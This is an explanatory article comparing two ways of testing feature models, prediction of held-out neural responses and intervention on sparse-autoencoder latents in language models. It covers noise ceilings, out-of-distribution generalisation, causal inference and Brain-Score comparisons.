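# Predicting Held-Out Responses and Intervening on Latents: Two Tests of Feature Models

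## What is a feature model, and what are the two tests of it?

A feature model describes what one internal part of a system represents. It links a neuron in a brain, or a neuron or direction in an artificial network, to a property of the input, such as the slant of an edge, a face, or a mention of a country. Neuroscientists build feature models from recordings of living brains and judge them mainly by how well they predict responses to stimuli not used to fit them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, build feature models for language models. They can also test a feature model by changing the internal quantity it describes and measuring the effect on the output.

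An experimenter shows an animal thousands of photographs and records how strongly a neuron in V4, an area partway along the brain's visual pathway, fires at each one. A computer model learns to predict the firing from the photograph, and the experimenter scores it on photographs held out from training. *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information* (2026) reports a model of this kind for V4 and for V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Noise in the recordings limits the score a model can reach, and this limit is called the noise ceiling. On held-out images, the model's predictions reached 0.79 of the noise ceiling in V4 and 0.81 in V1.

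The language-model example uses a latent (one entry in a learned dictionary of internal directions) in the small model GPT-2. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues the insides of language models, lists it under the automatic label "references to Turkey or Turkish-related contexts". If the label correctly describes what the latent does, switching the latent off should make the model less likely to finish a sentence about Turkey with the word "Turkish".

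Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, ran a similar experiment on a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They ranked the latents, which had numbers but no labels, by a statistical score of how closely their activations tracked the model's answers. Turning off the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish", from 0.349 to 0.353, while turning off the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403. This shows that a latent can track an answer closely and have almost no influence on it. It doesn't show how often this happens, because Guo and colleagues picked the case afterwards, by a rule that admitted only cases in which their own way of choosing latents had the larger effect.

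### The chain from input to output

Both examples fit one chain:

**input → internal response → output**

In the vision experiment, the input is a photograph, the internal response is the neuron's firing, and the output is what the animal does next. In the language model, the input is a text, the internal response is the latent's activation, and the output is a set of probabilities for the next word.

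The prediction test examines the link from input to internal response. The experimenter presents a new input and compares the feature model's predicted response with the actual one. The intervention test examines the link from internal response to output. The experimenter keeps the input the same, changes the internal response, and checks whether the output changes as the feature model implies. Each test examines only one link, so a score of 0.79 for V4 doesn't show what the rest of the brain does with V4's firing, and the Turkey experiment doesn't show which texts make a latent fire.

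The chain is a simplification, and neuroscientists have written about where it fails. In *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) divide the brain's processing at the same point. The encoder is everything that produces the activity in a chosen region, and the decoder is everything that uses this activity. The division therefore depends on which region the experimenter studies. If the experimenter chooses a region one stage later, processing that belonged to the decoder now belongs to the encoder.

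Their more serious caveat is that the chosen region may not lie on every causal path from input to output. In the primate visual system, about a third of all possible pairs of areas are connected, so signals have many ways around any one area. A language model has thousands of latents in a single layer and further routes through other layers. So if an experimenter removes one internal response and the output doesn't change, they can't tell from that alone whether the response never mattered or something else carried the same information.

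### Encoding models

An encoding model takes a stimulus and predicts the response of a neuron or brain region to it. The usual design has a fixed stage, which turns the stimulus into a list of numbers, and a fitted stage, which combines those numbers into a prediction. For a stimulus $s$ and a neuron $i$, the simplest version is

$$\hat{r}_i(s) = w_i \cdot \varphi(s) + c_i$$

where $\varphi(s)$ is the list of numbers describing the stimulus, $w_i$ holds one weight for each of them, and $c_i$ is a constant. Only the weights and the constant depend on the neuron. In the V1 and V4 model above, the fixed stage is an image-classification network, InceptionV3, cut off at an intermediate layer and frozen. Its builders fitted only a small readout for each neuron.

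*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) follows the formula closely. Two macaques had seen 22,248 pictures of objects while electrodes recorded from inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway. The study described each picture by 50 numbers taken from an artificial vision model and fitted the weights by ridge regression, which minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large weights. In each of five rounds, it fitted the weights on four fifths of the pictures and predicted the responses to the remaining fifth. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the recorded responses. The study repeated this for 162 vision models to rank them by score.

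Feature models are tested on held-out pictures because a model with many weights can fit chance patterns in its training data. How much a good score means depends on how new the test data are. Kriegeskorte and Douglas distinguish new recordings of the same stimuli, new stimuli from the same population, and stimuli from a different population. Their example predicts the stimulus from brain activity, but the same point applies to models that predict activity from the stimulus. A classifier trained on the retina's responses to one photograph of a cat and one of a dog will also succeed on new recordings of responses to those two photographs. Concluding that the retina sorts animals into cats and dogs would require the classifier to succeed on cats and dogs that weren't in its training data.

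### Sparse autoencoders

Inside a language model, the state of a layer at a given word is a vector $h$ of $d$ numbers, its activation. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small second network that rewrites $h$ as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It has two steps. The encoder computes the weights:

$$z = f(h), \qquad \text{for example} \qquad f(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + c)$$

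where $W$ and $c$ are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder adds the directions back up:

$$\hat{h} = b + Dz = b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Each $z_j$ is the activation of one latent, and the matching column $d_j$ of the matrix $D$ is that latent's decoder direction. The vector $b$ is a constant offset. The dictionary usually has many more latents than the vector it describes has numbers. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines GPT-2 small, among other models, and each layer's dictionary there has 24,576 latents for an activation vector of 768 numbers. For any one word, nearly all the latents are zero.

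Training produces this sparsity by minimising, on average over many activations,

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)$$

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises the use of many latents, for instance by adding up the sizes of their activations, and the researcher sets its strength $\lambda$. Some designs instead keep a fixed number of the largest activations and drop the rest. The reconstruction error, $e = h - \hat{h}$, is the part of $h$ that the dictionary fails to reproduce. To switch off latent $j$, the experimenter subtracts $z_j d_j$ from $h$ and leaves everything else unchanged, including the error.

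Training produces a dictionary of numbered directions without labels, because nothing in this objective refers to meaning. A person or another language model later labels a latent by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly and writing a description.

The terms "encoder" and "decoder" can mislead readers who come from neuroscience. For Kriegeskorte and Douglas, an encoder goes from the stimulus to the brain's response, and a decoder goes from that response towards behaviour. An SAE's encoder starts from the activation, and its decoder reconstructs that same activation. Both parts of an SAE therefore belong to the middle stage of the chain, where the activation corresponds to the brain's response.

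Some interpretability researchers returned to single neurons in late 2026. Both tests apply equally to neurons because, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the model's running state, just as a latent does to a reconstruction.

### Two meanings of "predicting held-out responses"

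The two kinds of model differ mainly in what they must match. A recorded neuron fires whether or not anyone models it, so an encoding model can be wrong about it. A latent exists only because someone trained a dictionary, and the encoder computes its value from the network's own activations. This computation has no noise, even on a new text, so in that sense a dictionary can't mispredict its own latents. "Predicting held-out responses" therefore has to mean something else for a dictionary, and researchers use the phrase for two separate things.

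One is reconstruction, in which the researcher runs the network on new texts, passes the activations through the SAE, and measures how close $\hat{h}$ comes to $h$. This evaluates the dictionary as a whole, and a dictionary could reconstruct activations well even if no one can interpret its latents. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, therefore distinguishes good reconstruction from the recovery of a known underlying structure. Reconstruction also does not test how the input text produces the activations, since the SAE never receives the text.

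The other is prediction from a verbal description. A judge, usually another language model, reads the latent's label and a new text and predicts whether, or how strongly, the latent fires. This is the real counterpart of an encoding model because it predicts a response from a stimulus, with the label and the judge in place of the fitted weights. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a description as a hypothesis and grade the evidence for it. A few hand-picked texts on which the latent fires are weak evidence. Correct predictions on unseen texts, both with and without the described property, are stronger. Correct predictions on hard negatives, which are texts that seem to have the property but don't, are stronger still.

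*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a latent that shows why hard negatives are useful. Its label is "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts", but it fires on "moral" and on word fragments containing "or" as well as on "Morocco". A judge who compared passages about Morocco with random passages might well find the label adequate, but a passage full of words like "morning", "moral" and "morsel" would reveal the error. The same caution applies to a result in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Written descriptions of neurons predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, but this was measured against random text, which is an easier comparison than hard negatives.

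### Three claims behind "represents"

People who build feature models tend to report them in sentences like "this unit represents Turkey". Such a sentence can make at least three claims.

- **The response claim:** the unit responds to Turkey. Its activation is high when the text concerns Turkey and low otherwise.
- **The effect claim:** the unit's value affects the output as Turkey should. Raising it makes Turkish matters more likely in what the model writes, and lowering it makes them less likely.
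- **The use claim:** the system normally uses the unit to handle Turkey. When nobody interferes and the model answers "Turkish", the information that led to the answer passed through this unit.

Lamsiyah and colleagues draw a similar distinction for sentiment. A latent may predict sentiment, serve to steer it, or carry the model's decision about it, and each of these needs its own test. Kriegeskorte and Douglas reserve "represents" for something close to the use claim. For them, a pattern of activity represents information only if it serves to convey that information to later regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. Even a high score for an encoding model can't establish this.

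The prediction test checks the response claim and the intervention test checks the effect claim. A unit can do well on one and badly on the other. The Morocco latent does poorly on the response claim stated in its label. But when the experimenters forced its activation up, a model that had named Algeria as a country in North Africa named Morocco instead. On a different prompt, the same intervention produced more mentions of mornings and none of Morocco. A latent for something like the letters "mor" would fit these observations about as well as the label does, and anyone who had tried only the North Africa prompt would have missed this alternative.

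The use claim is harder to establish. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes latents in GPT-2 that fire for particular names, in a task where the model has to pick the right one of two people. Switching off one of these latents lowered the model's preference for the correct name by 0.67 logits on average (logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities) on prompts where the latent's own name was the answer, and had essentially no effect on the others. That is good support for the effect claim. But removing fifteen such latents at once still left the model choosing correctly on 98% of prompts, so the latents contribute to the answer without being necessary for it. The use claim could still be true, because a network can use one route while having others available, but these latents can't be the only route by which the name reaches the output.

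A unit can also look more or less dispensable depending on the dictionary. Cho and colleagues studied latents that fire on a single word and its variants. Switching one off significantly lowered the model's logit for that word in 178 of the 208 layers they tested across seven model-SAE pairings. With one family of SAEs, though, the word returned to within twice its earlier rank among the model's candidates 96–98% of the time.

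Lamsiyah and colleagues count a targeted intervention with the predicted effect as moderate evidence for a claim about mechanism. They consider the evidence stronger if it also includes controls for reconstruction error and tests of alternative pathways through the network. These additions make sense because an intervention can put the network into a state that no ordinary text produces, and the output may then change through a pathway that the network does not use on ordinary text.

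## How well do encoding models predict neural responses to new stimuli?

Carandini, Demb and colleagues argued in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (2005) that the ultimate test of what scientists know about the visual system is whether they can predict its response to any stimulus, including the scenes an animal normally sees. At the time, researchers had tested few models this way. Physiologists had built the models mostly from responses to spots, bars, gratings (striped patterns) and white noise, in which brightness varies at random.

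Simple stimuli aren't enough because neurons aren't linear. If they were, the response to two patterns shown together would equal the sum of the responses to each alone, and an experimenter could predict the response to any picture by measuring the response to each point of light and adding up the results. But neurons can't fire at negative rates, they become less sensitive when a scene is bright or high in contrast, and patterns outside the region they normally respond to can alter their firing. A model that accurately predicts responses to gratings can therefore fail on a picture of a forest. Some contributors to the review also expected natural scenes to bring out the nonlinearities that matter most for vision, because those are the scenes the visual system has to handle.

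The authors agreed that models should be tested with natural scenes but disagreed on whether to fit models to them as well. Those against fitting to natural scenes thought that a realistic model would be too nonlinear to fit to such complicated data. They pointed to Hodgkin and Huxley, who held a cell's voltage fixed to work out how nerve impulses arise, without trying to imitate natural input. Those in favour doubted that gratings would ever reveal what neurons in later visual areas respond to.

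A model of the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), the relay between the retina and the cortex, illustrates the more cautious approach. Its builders used gratings to measure how brightness and contrast change a neuron's sensitivity, and fixed those parameters. They then predicted responses to clips from Disney's *Tarzan* and footage from a camera on a cat's head. A purely linear model predicted the timing of the responses correctly but not their size. The model with adjustable sensitivity predicted their size better, even though both models had the same two parameters left to fit.

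### From recordings to a score

Experimenters score an encoding model on held-out stimuli. They show the animal each stimulus several times and average the responses, which removes some of the variation in a neuron's response to the same image. The score is usually the correlation between the predicted and averaged responses, or the square of that correlation, which is the share of the variance the model explains.

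Some noise survives the averaging, and no model of the stimulus can predict it. A raw correlation of 0.5 could come from an excellent model of a noisy neuron or from a poor model of a reliable one. Schoppe, Harper and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models*, set out a correction for this. They divide the variance of a single-trial response into signal power, $SP$, which the stimulus determines, and noise power, $NP$, which does not repeat. Averaging $N$ trials leaves the signal power as it was and divides the noise power by $N$. Even a perfect model would therefore reach a correlation of only

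$$CC_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{SP}{SP + NP/N}}$$

with the averaged responses. This is the noise ceiling. The normalized correlation coefficient is the raw correlation divided by the ceiling:

$$CC_{\text{norm}} = \frac{CC_{\text{raw}}}{CC_{\max}}$$

Its square is the share of the explainable variance that the model explains.

Suppose a neuron has a signal variance of 4 and a noise variance of 12 per trial, and the animal sees each test stimulus 4 times. The averaged response has a variance of $4 + 12/4 = 7$, so the ceiling on the correlation is $\sqrt{4/7}$, or about 0.76. A model with a raw correlation of 0.53 then has a normalized correlation of $0.53/0.76 \approx 0.70$. Squaring the two correlations shows that the model explains 49% of the explainable variance but only 28% of the total variance in the averaged responses. With 20 repeats, the ceiling would rise to 0.93 and the raw correlation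 to about 0.65. With one presentation, the ceiling would be 0.50 and the raw correlation 0.35. The normalized correlation is 0.70 in all three cases because dividing by the ceiling corrects for the noise that remains after averaging.

Nobody knows the signal power in advance, but the repeats make it possible to estimate it. Let $TP$ be the average variance of a single trial, here $4 + 12 = 16$, and let $\bar{r}$ be the response averaged over trials. Then

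$$SP = \frac{N\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar{r}) - TP}{N-1} = \frac{4 \times 7 - 16}{3} = 4$$

The formula works because averaging across trials cancels some of the noise but preserves the signal. If more of the single-trial variance remains in the average, then more of that variance was signal.

An older method splits the trials into two halves and correlates their averages. In the example, each half contains two trials, so the halves correlate at $4/(4+6) = 0.40$. The Spearman–Brown correction, a standard adjustment for the smaller number of trials in each half, raises this to $4/7 \approx 0.57$. This is the square of the ceiling, so it is the largest fraction of variance a model can explain. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, cite work by van Bree and colleagues which found that researchers often mistake it for the highest possible correlation.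 Someone making that mistake here would divide the model's correlation of 0.53 by 0.57 and get 0.93, a nearly perfect score for a model that misses half of the explainable variance.

A model's score also depends on the measure used. A correlation does not change if every prediction is too high by the same amount or too large by the same factor. Schoppe and colleagues think this is reasonable because such errors are easy to fix. Another measure, signal power explained, falls when predictions vary too much, and can go far below zero for poor models. Across 77 neurons in the auditory cortex of ferrets, setting negative values to zero raised the average signal power explained from 15% to over 19%.

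"Noise" here means variation in the neuron's response across repeats of the same stimulus, including variation caused by activity elsewhere in the brain that may matter a good deal to the animal. In the worked example, noise makes up three quarters of the single-trial variance, so a model that reached the ceiling would capture the stimulus's full effect on this neuron's firing rate but leave most of the variation between single trials unexplained.

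### When the ceiling itself is wrong

The formula for the ceiling assumes that a stimulus evokes the same underlying response at every showing, with only the noise changing. But the response can change as a picture becomes familiar, or between sessions as the subject's state changes. In some experiments, the "repeats" are different people watching the same film once each. Maier and colleagues showed that in such cases the usual estimators treat part of the real response as noise and put the ceiling too low. Since the score is divided by the ceiling, the normalized score comes out too high.

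In the example, the signal variance of the averaged response is 4 and the noise variance is 12. If the underlying response also varies across the four showings, with a variance of 3, then by the formula that Maier and colleagues derive, the true ceiling is still 0.76, but the estimate drops to $\sqrt{3/7}$, or about 0.65. The model's normalized correlation rises from 0.70 to 0.81, and its share of explainable variance from 49% to 66%, although its predictions haven't changed. More repeats shrink this error. Noise that several trials share, such as a slow drift in the equipment, causes the opposite error because it looks like signal and raises the estimated ceiling.

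When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting an interval from the raw score to the score divided by that bound, here 0.53 to 0.81. They checked their formulas against simulations and compared the estimators' behaviour with three human datasets, two from fMRI (which tracks brain activity through blood oxygen) and one from EEG (which uses electrodes on the scalp). They didn't test single-neuron recordings. Those experiments usually repeat a stimulus within one animal, so the problem is probably milder than when trials come from different people, but nobody has yet measured by how much.

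### Scores from the retina to V4

Some of the highest early scores come from the retina, with a very simple stimulus. Carandini and colleagues describe a recording from a ganglion cell, one of the neurons that carry the retina's output to the brain, in the retina of a guinea pig. A spot of light over the cell flickered at random. The linear-nonlinear-Poisson model of this cell has three stages:

1. It multiplies the brightness at each recent moment by a fitted weight and adds up the results.
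2. It converts the sum to a firing rate through a fixed curve, which never goes below zero.
3. It treats the spikes as random events occurring at that rate.

The experimenters fitted the model to 100 seconds of flicker and tested it on 20 repeats of new flicker with the same average brightness and contrast. The squared correlation, $r^2$, was 0.81. This is a share of the total variance, not corrected for noise, so the share of explainable variance may have been higher.

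The reference point for the cortex at the time was *Predicting neuronal responses during natural vision* (David and Gallant, 2005), a study of 72 V1 neurons in two awake macaques. The animals kept their eyes still while a film gave each neuron roughly the stimulation it would have received if the animal had been looking around a natural scene. David and Gallant fitted their models to about 90% of the data and tested them on the rest, 5 to 10 seconds per neuron.

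A linear model gives a weight to each pixel at each recent moment. A Fourier power model first converts every frame into the amount of pattern at each orientation and stripe width, discarding the stripes' exact positions, and then applies weights. Discarding position suits V1's complex cells, which respond to stripes of the right orientation anywhere within a small region. A light stripe and a dark stripe at the same spot both excite such a cell, so no single weight for that spot can be right. For one apparent complex cell, the linear model explained 3% of the variance and the Fourier power model explained 37%. For a cell that did depend on the stripes' position, the linear model explained 29% and the Fourier power model 14%.

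Averaged over neurons, the linear model explained 21% of the explainable variance and the Fourier power model 40%. The raw figures were 13% and 19%. David and Gallant corrected these for noise in the test responses and then estimated how well each model would do with unlimited fitting data. For one neuron, the Fourier power model explained 10% of the variance in a single test trial, 18% after the noise correction, and 25% after extrapolation to unlimited fitting data. The 40% is therefore an estimate of what this type of model could achieve, averaged over the 49 neurons with enough data for the extrapolation. Dividing by a modern noise ceiling would correct only for noise in the test responses and give a lower number.

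Predictions were much worse in V4, where Carandini and colleagues reported preliminary results the same year from a Fourier power model that predicted about 10% of the explainable variance. These percentages cover only recorded neurons. Bruno Olshausen, who co-wrote the review, had estimated with David Field that the usual way of searching for neurons with an electrode favours the most active ones and may miss as many as 60% of the neurons in V1. Combining this estimate with the low prediction scores, they concluded that as much as 85% of V1's function remained unexplained.

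Deep neural networks then raised the scores. Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019), in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, described two ways to use them. The first is to take features from a network already trained to recognise objects and fit only a readout to the neurons, as in the V1 and V4 model of the previous section. The second is to train a network directly on the neural responses.

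In *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2023) recorded V4 responses from three macaques over 44 sessions, with about 50 neurons and 2,000 images in each, and kept four sessions for testing. Their model passes an image through the early and middle layers of ResNet50, an object-recognition network, then through an ensemble of smaller networks trained on V4 responses, and finally through a separate linear readout for each neuron. They did not train the ensemble on the four test sessions, so the test involved new neurons as well as new images.

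This model explained about 60% of the variance after correction for noise. Models with only a linear readout on top of an object-recognition network explained about 40%, and the best of them had a median of 0.45. The gain came mainly from the nonlinear mapping from ResNet50 to the neurons, more recording sessions, averaging over many networks, and choosing some of the training images adaptively during the experiments.

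A low held-out score can mean that the model has the wrong form, or just that there was too little data to fit it. In the preprint, Cowley and colleagues also trained a small five-layer network directly on their recordings, and it reached a median score of only 0.11. They then used the large model to predict responses to 12 million images, trained the small network on those predictions, and removed the parts that contributed little. The resulting compact models, one for each neuron, reached 0.55. A network of this size could evidently describe the neurons quite well, but the recordings alone were too few to fit it.

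The peer-reviewed version, *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* (Cowley, Stan and colleagues, 2026), reports compact models with 5,000 times fewer parameters than the large model and comparable accuracy. It finds that models of V1 and inferior temporal cortex also compress well. A Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory news article about the paper, *AI, monkey brains, and the virtue of small thinking*, gives the large model's advantage over competing models as more than 30%, while the preprint gave about 50%. Different baselines may explain some of this discrepancy, since 0.60 is 33% higher than 0.45 and 50% higher than 0.40.

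Other recent models score about as well or better, including the V1 and V4 model from the previous section, which reaches 0.79 of the noise ceiling in V4. A score given as a fraction of the noise ceiling is ambiguous. Here, 0.79 means 79% of the explainable variance if it is a ratio of variances, but 62% if it is a ratio of correlations. Some groups now aim for simplicity as much as accuracy, including Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues, who study V1 in *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* (2025). Others aim for breadth, including Meta, whose *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) presents a model that predicts how the human brain responds to almost any sight or sound.

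Larger vision networks alone may not raise prediction scores much further. Researchers at EPFL varied the computing power and data used to train networks before fitting them to brain recordings. Predictions of brain responses improved with scale and then levelled off on every benchmark, and adding data helped more than adding parameters.

Predictions of V4 responses have clearly improved greatly over two decades, but the early figure of 10% and the recent figures of 60% or more aren't directly comparable. The 10% comes from responses to a rapid sequence of images, and the 60% from responses to separate still images, with spikes counted over 100 milliseconds. David and Gallant predicted V1's firing in 14-millisecond steps during a film, which is harder because the model also has to get the timing right. Carandini and colleagues had already complained in 2005 that nobody could compare models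 properly because groups used different stimuli, timescales and measures of quality. Public benchmarks such as Brain-Score, which ranks artificial networks on shared recordings, have since removed some of this difficulty.

### How the score depends on the test stimuli

The retinal model's $r^2$ of 0.81 holds for flicker at one contrast. When contrast rises, the cell becomes less sensitive and responds to a shorter stretch of the recent past, so the fitted weights no longer apply. An experimenter can fit new weights for the new contrast, but contrast changes constantly in a natural film, and the model has no rule for adjusting the weights to match. Carandini and colleagues expected the model's performance to degrade quickly after almost any change to the test stimulus. They report something similar in V1, where models fitted to gratings, rapid sequences of natural images or natural films each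 predicted responses to new stimuli of their own class better than responses to the other two classes.

Deep networks have the same weakness. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models* (Madan, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced MacaqueITBench, a dataset of neural recordings, mostly from inferior temporal cortex, of seven macaques viewing a total of 8,233 different photographs over 109 sessions. For each session, Madan and colleagues fitted linear readouts from eight pretrained networks and tested them on held-out images. In the ordinary test, these were a random quarter of the images. In the harder test, they differed systematically from the training images, for instance by being the quarter with the most saturated colours.

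On the harder test, the models kept between 20% and 66% of their ordinary score when the held-out images were those with the highest values of hue, saturation, brightness, contrast or colour temperature. These are all photographs of everyday things, and a person would hardly call the more saturated ones a different kind of picture. Madan and colleagues also used an object-recognition network to measure how far each test image lay from its nearest training image, and found that the score fell as the average distance rose (a rank correlation of −0.49). Some of the drop may arise because a group of similar images can evoke less varied responses, which lowers the correlation within that group even when the model's errors are no larger. This effect is unlikely to account for a loss of 80%, but the ratios probably overstate how badly the models fail.

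A human dataset has a much starker contrast between training and test images. In an fMRI project called the Natural Scenes Dataset, eight people viewed more than 70,000 photographs of natural scenes between them. For *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*, Gifford, Cichy and colleagues (2025) scanned the same people again with 284 controlled images, including noise patterns, spiral gratings, single words, and scenes that were upside down or low in contrast. Models fitted to the natural scenes predicted responses to these images less well than responses to new natural scenes, in both early and later visual areas. Gifford and colleagues divided the models' scores by a separate noise ceiling for each set of images, so noisier recordings don't explain the difference.

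The new images also changed which model predicted responses better. Gifford and colleagues compared AlexNet, an early object-recognition network, with a vision transformer, a more recent design. On natural scenes, AlexNet did better in early visual areas and the transformer did better in later ones, with differences of at most 10 percentage points of explained variance. On the synthetic images, the transformer did better in both, by up to 25 points. They also compared two networks with the same architecture, one trained with image labels and one without. On natural scenes, each did better in some areas, but on the synthetic images, the network trained without labels did better in both early and later areas.

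The synthetic images are largely simple patterns that drive early visual areas more than later ones, so the ranking is more trustworthy for the early areas. The timing of the images also differed between the two experiments, though Gifford and colleagues scored the models by correlation, which is insensitive to an overall change in response size. Even so, two models that did almost equally well on new photographs made quite different predictions for other kinds of images, and testing them on a random held-out set of photographs could not have revealed this.

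## What does accurate prediction show about how the brain works?

If the experimenter chose the stimuli, an accurate encoding model can support the causal claim that something about the stimulus affects the neuron's response, which is the first step from input to output. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, worked out when this inference holds. They define one variable as a cause of another if intervening to set the first to different values changes how the second behaves.

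When a neuron's firing varies with the picture on the screen, the picture may affect the neuron, the neuron may affect which picture appears, or something else may affect both. Picking the pictures at random rules out the last two explanations, because neither the neuron nor anything that affects it can influence a random choice. If the firing doesn't vary with the picture, then the picture doesn't affect it, assuming the picture doesn't act on the neuron along two routes that cancel exactly. This second rule is harder to apply, because an experimenter with limited data can't be sure there is no variation.

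A stimulus may affect a brain signal only indirectly. Weichwald and colleagues recorded EEG from men as they followed on-screen instructions to rest or plan a reaching movement, and measured rhythms of 8–14 cycles per second from six sources in the brain. All six changed with the instruction, so the instruction affected them all. The researchers then trained a classifier to recover the instruction from the six signals together, and scrambled one signal at a time. Accuracy fell reliably only for the sources in sensorimotor and visual cortex. The other four seemed to add no information about the instruction, and Weichwald and colleagues concluded that the instruction affected those four only through other measured activity. An encoding model alone would not have distinguished them from the other two.

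### Properties that occur together

Choosing pictures at random lets an experimenter show that the picture affects the neuron, but a feature model is a narrower claim about one property of the picture. In natural photographs, properties are correlated. A photograph of distant things usually contains land and sky, and its edges run in characteristic directions. Choosing photographs at random therefore doesn't vary distance separately from these other properties.

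Lescroart, Stansbury and Gallant (2015), in *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models*, examined this problem in three areas of the human brain that respond to scenes. Different researchers had proposed that these areas represent the amount of pattern at each orientation and stripe width, the distance of things in the scene, or the categories of objects in it. The team turned each proposal into an encoding model, fitted the models to fMRI recordings from four people who viewed 1,260 photographs, and tested them on responses to 126 other photographs.

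Lescroart and colleagues then compared what each model explained alone with what the models explained together. Suppose, hypothetically, that a distance model explains 18% of the variance, a category model 20%, and the two together 22%. Only the category model explains 4 of those 22 points, only the distance model explains 2, and both explain the other 16. In the real recordings, the three models shared most of the variance they explained, and each added little of its own. They concluded that there was no good basis for preferring any of the three.

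A convincing case for one property probably needs both controlled pictures, which separate it from the properties that usually accompany it, and natural pictures, which show that the result holds more widely. Controlled pictures alone may not be enough because, as with gratings, responses to a narrow range of pictures may not carry over to others. Lescroart and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to controlled pictures, because almost every earlier study had chosen or altered its pictures to bring out the property it was about.

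Even a model that beats all its rivals doesn't single out its own features. Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn against the "feature fallacy", which is to treat a model's success as evidence for the particular features that went into it. The simple encoding model introduced earlier predicts a response from $w \cdot \varphi(s)$, the features of the stimulus multiplied by fitted weights. Let $Q$ be a rotation, which replaces each feature with a mixture of all of them. Then

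$$(Qw)\cdot(Q\varphi(s)) = w\cdot\varphi(s)$$

so the mixed features, with weights $Qw$, give exactly the same prediction for every stimulus. Ridge regression doesn't break the tie, because a rotation leaves the overall size of the weights unchanged and the penalty stays the same. A good score is evidence for what the features can predict together, and many other sets of features would have earned it too.

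### What the response is used for

Accurate prediction is not evidence of the second link, from the neuron's response to behaviour. An experimenter could compute an encoding model's score in the same way even if the neuron's firing had no further effect.

Recording behaviour alongside neural activity doesn't show which neurons cause the behaviour. A neuron that triggers an eye movement might also excite a neighbour that has no influence on the eyes. Both neurons would fire with the movement, but only the first would cause it. Weichwald and colleagues therefore count a response that varies with behaviour as only a potential cause. To rule out a common cause, the experimenter would have to stimulate or silence the neuron.

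One of their examples is a review of research on emotional memory, which took a correlation between hippocampal and amygdala activity as support for the view that the amygdala improves memory by acting on the hippocampus. On that view, amygdala activity should vary with memory, and the relation should disappear once the analysis controls for hippocampal activity. But both predictions would also hold if the hippocampus drove memory and the amygdala separately. If both came true, the recordings would justify concluding only that the amygdala doesn't affect memory directly.

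### Brain-Score and the inference to a shared mechanism

Researchers often want to draw a larger conclusion, that an artificial network which predicts a brain area well also works as that area does. Brain-Score, the public benchmark mentioned earlier, is the usual basis for such comparisons. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, describe its measure for inferior temporal cortex, which uses recordings from 168 sites in macaques that saw 3,200 images of objects:

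1. The researcher shows the network the same images and takes the activations of one chosen layer.
2. The researcher splits the images into ten parts and, on nine of them, fits a linear regression from the activations to the responses at each site. The regression first condenses the activations into 25 components.
3. The regression predicts the responses to the remaining images, and the researcher correlates these predictions with the recordings, site by site. Each of the ten parts takes a turn as the test set.
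4. The score is the median correlation over sites, averaged over the ten rounds and divided by the noise ceiling, which is 0.82 for these recordings.

The regression can combine the layer's units in whatever proportions predict best. A high score therefore shows that a weighted sum can extract much of the information needed to predict the neurons' responses from the layer. It doesn't show that the network computes this information by the same steps as the brain.

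Networks with quite different designs also get nearly the same score. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested fifteen networks on Brain-Score. Some were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over the image, and others were transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to combine information from distant parts of the image. The scores had a standard deviation of only 0.016 for inferior temporal cortex, and 0.021 and 0.023 for the intermediate areas V2 and V4. Either all these networks are about equally good models of the brain, or the score doesn't capture the differences between them. We can't determine which from brain recordings alone, because nobody knows in advance which networks are better models of the brain.

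### A known network in place of the brain

Han and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the brain with artificial networks whose design they knew. They used six networks: three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), a transformer, a "mixer" network, and CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections that feed activity back to earlier stages. Each network in turn stood in for the brain. The researchers treated 3,000 units from each of its layers as recorded neurons and tested which of the six candidates predicted them best. One candidate always had the same architecture as the stand-in, though it had usually been trained from different random starting weights. That and the absence of noise made the test much easier than a real experiment.

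The right architecture scored highest for most layers, but not for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. For example, CORnet-S, a recurrent network, was the best match for some of ResNet18's activations. A scientist who trusted the score would have concluded that the system had recurrent connections, which ResNet18 lacks. Neuroscientists have similarly cited the higher scores of recurrent networks as part of the case for recurrent processing in the brain's visual pathway.

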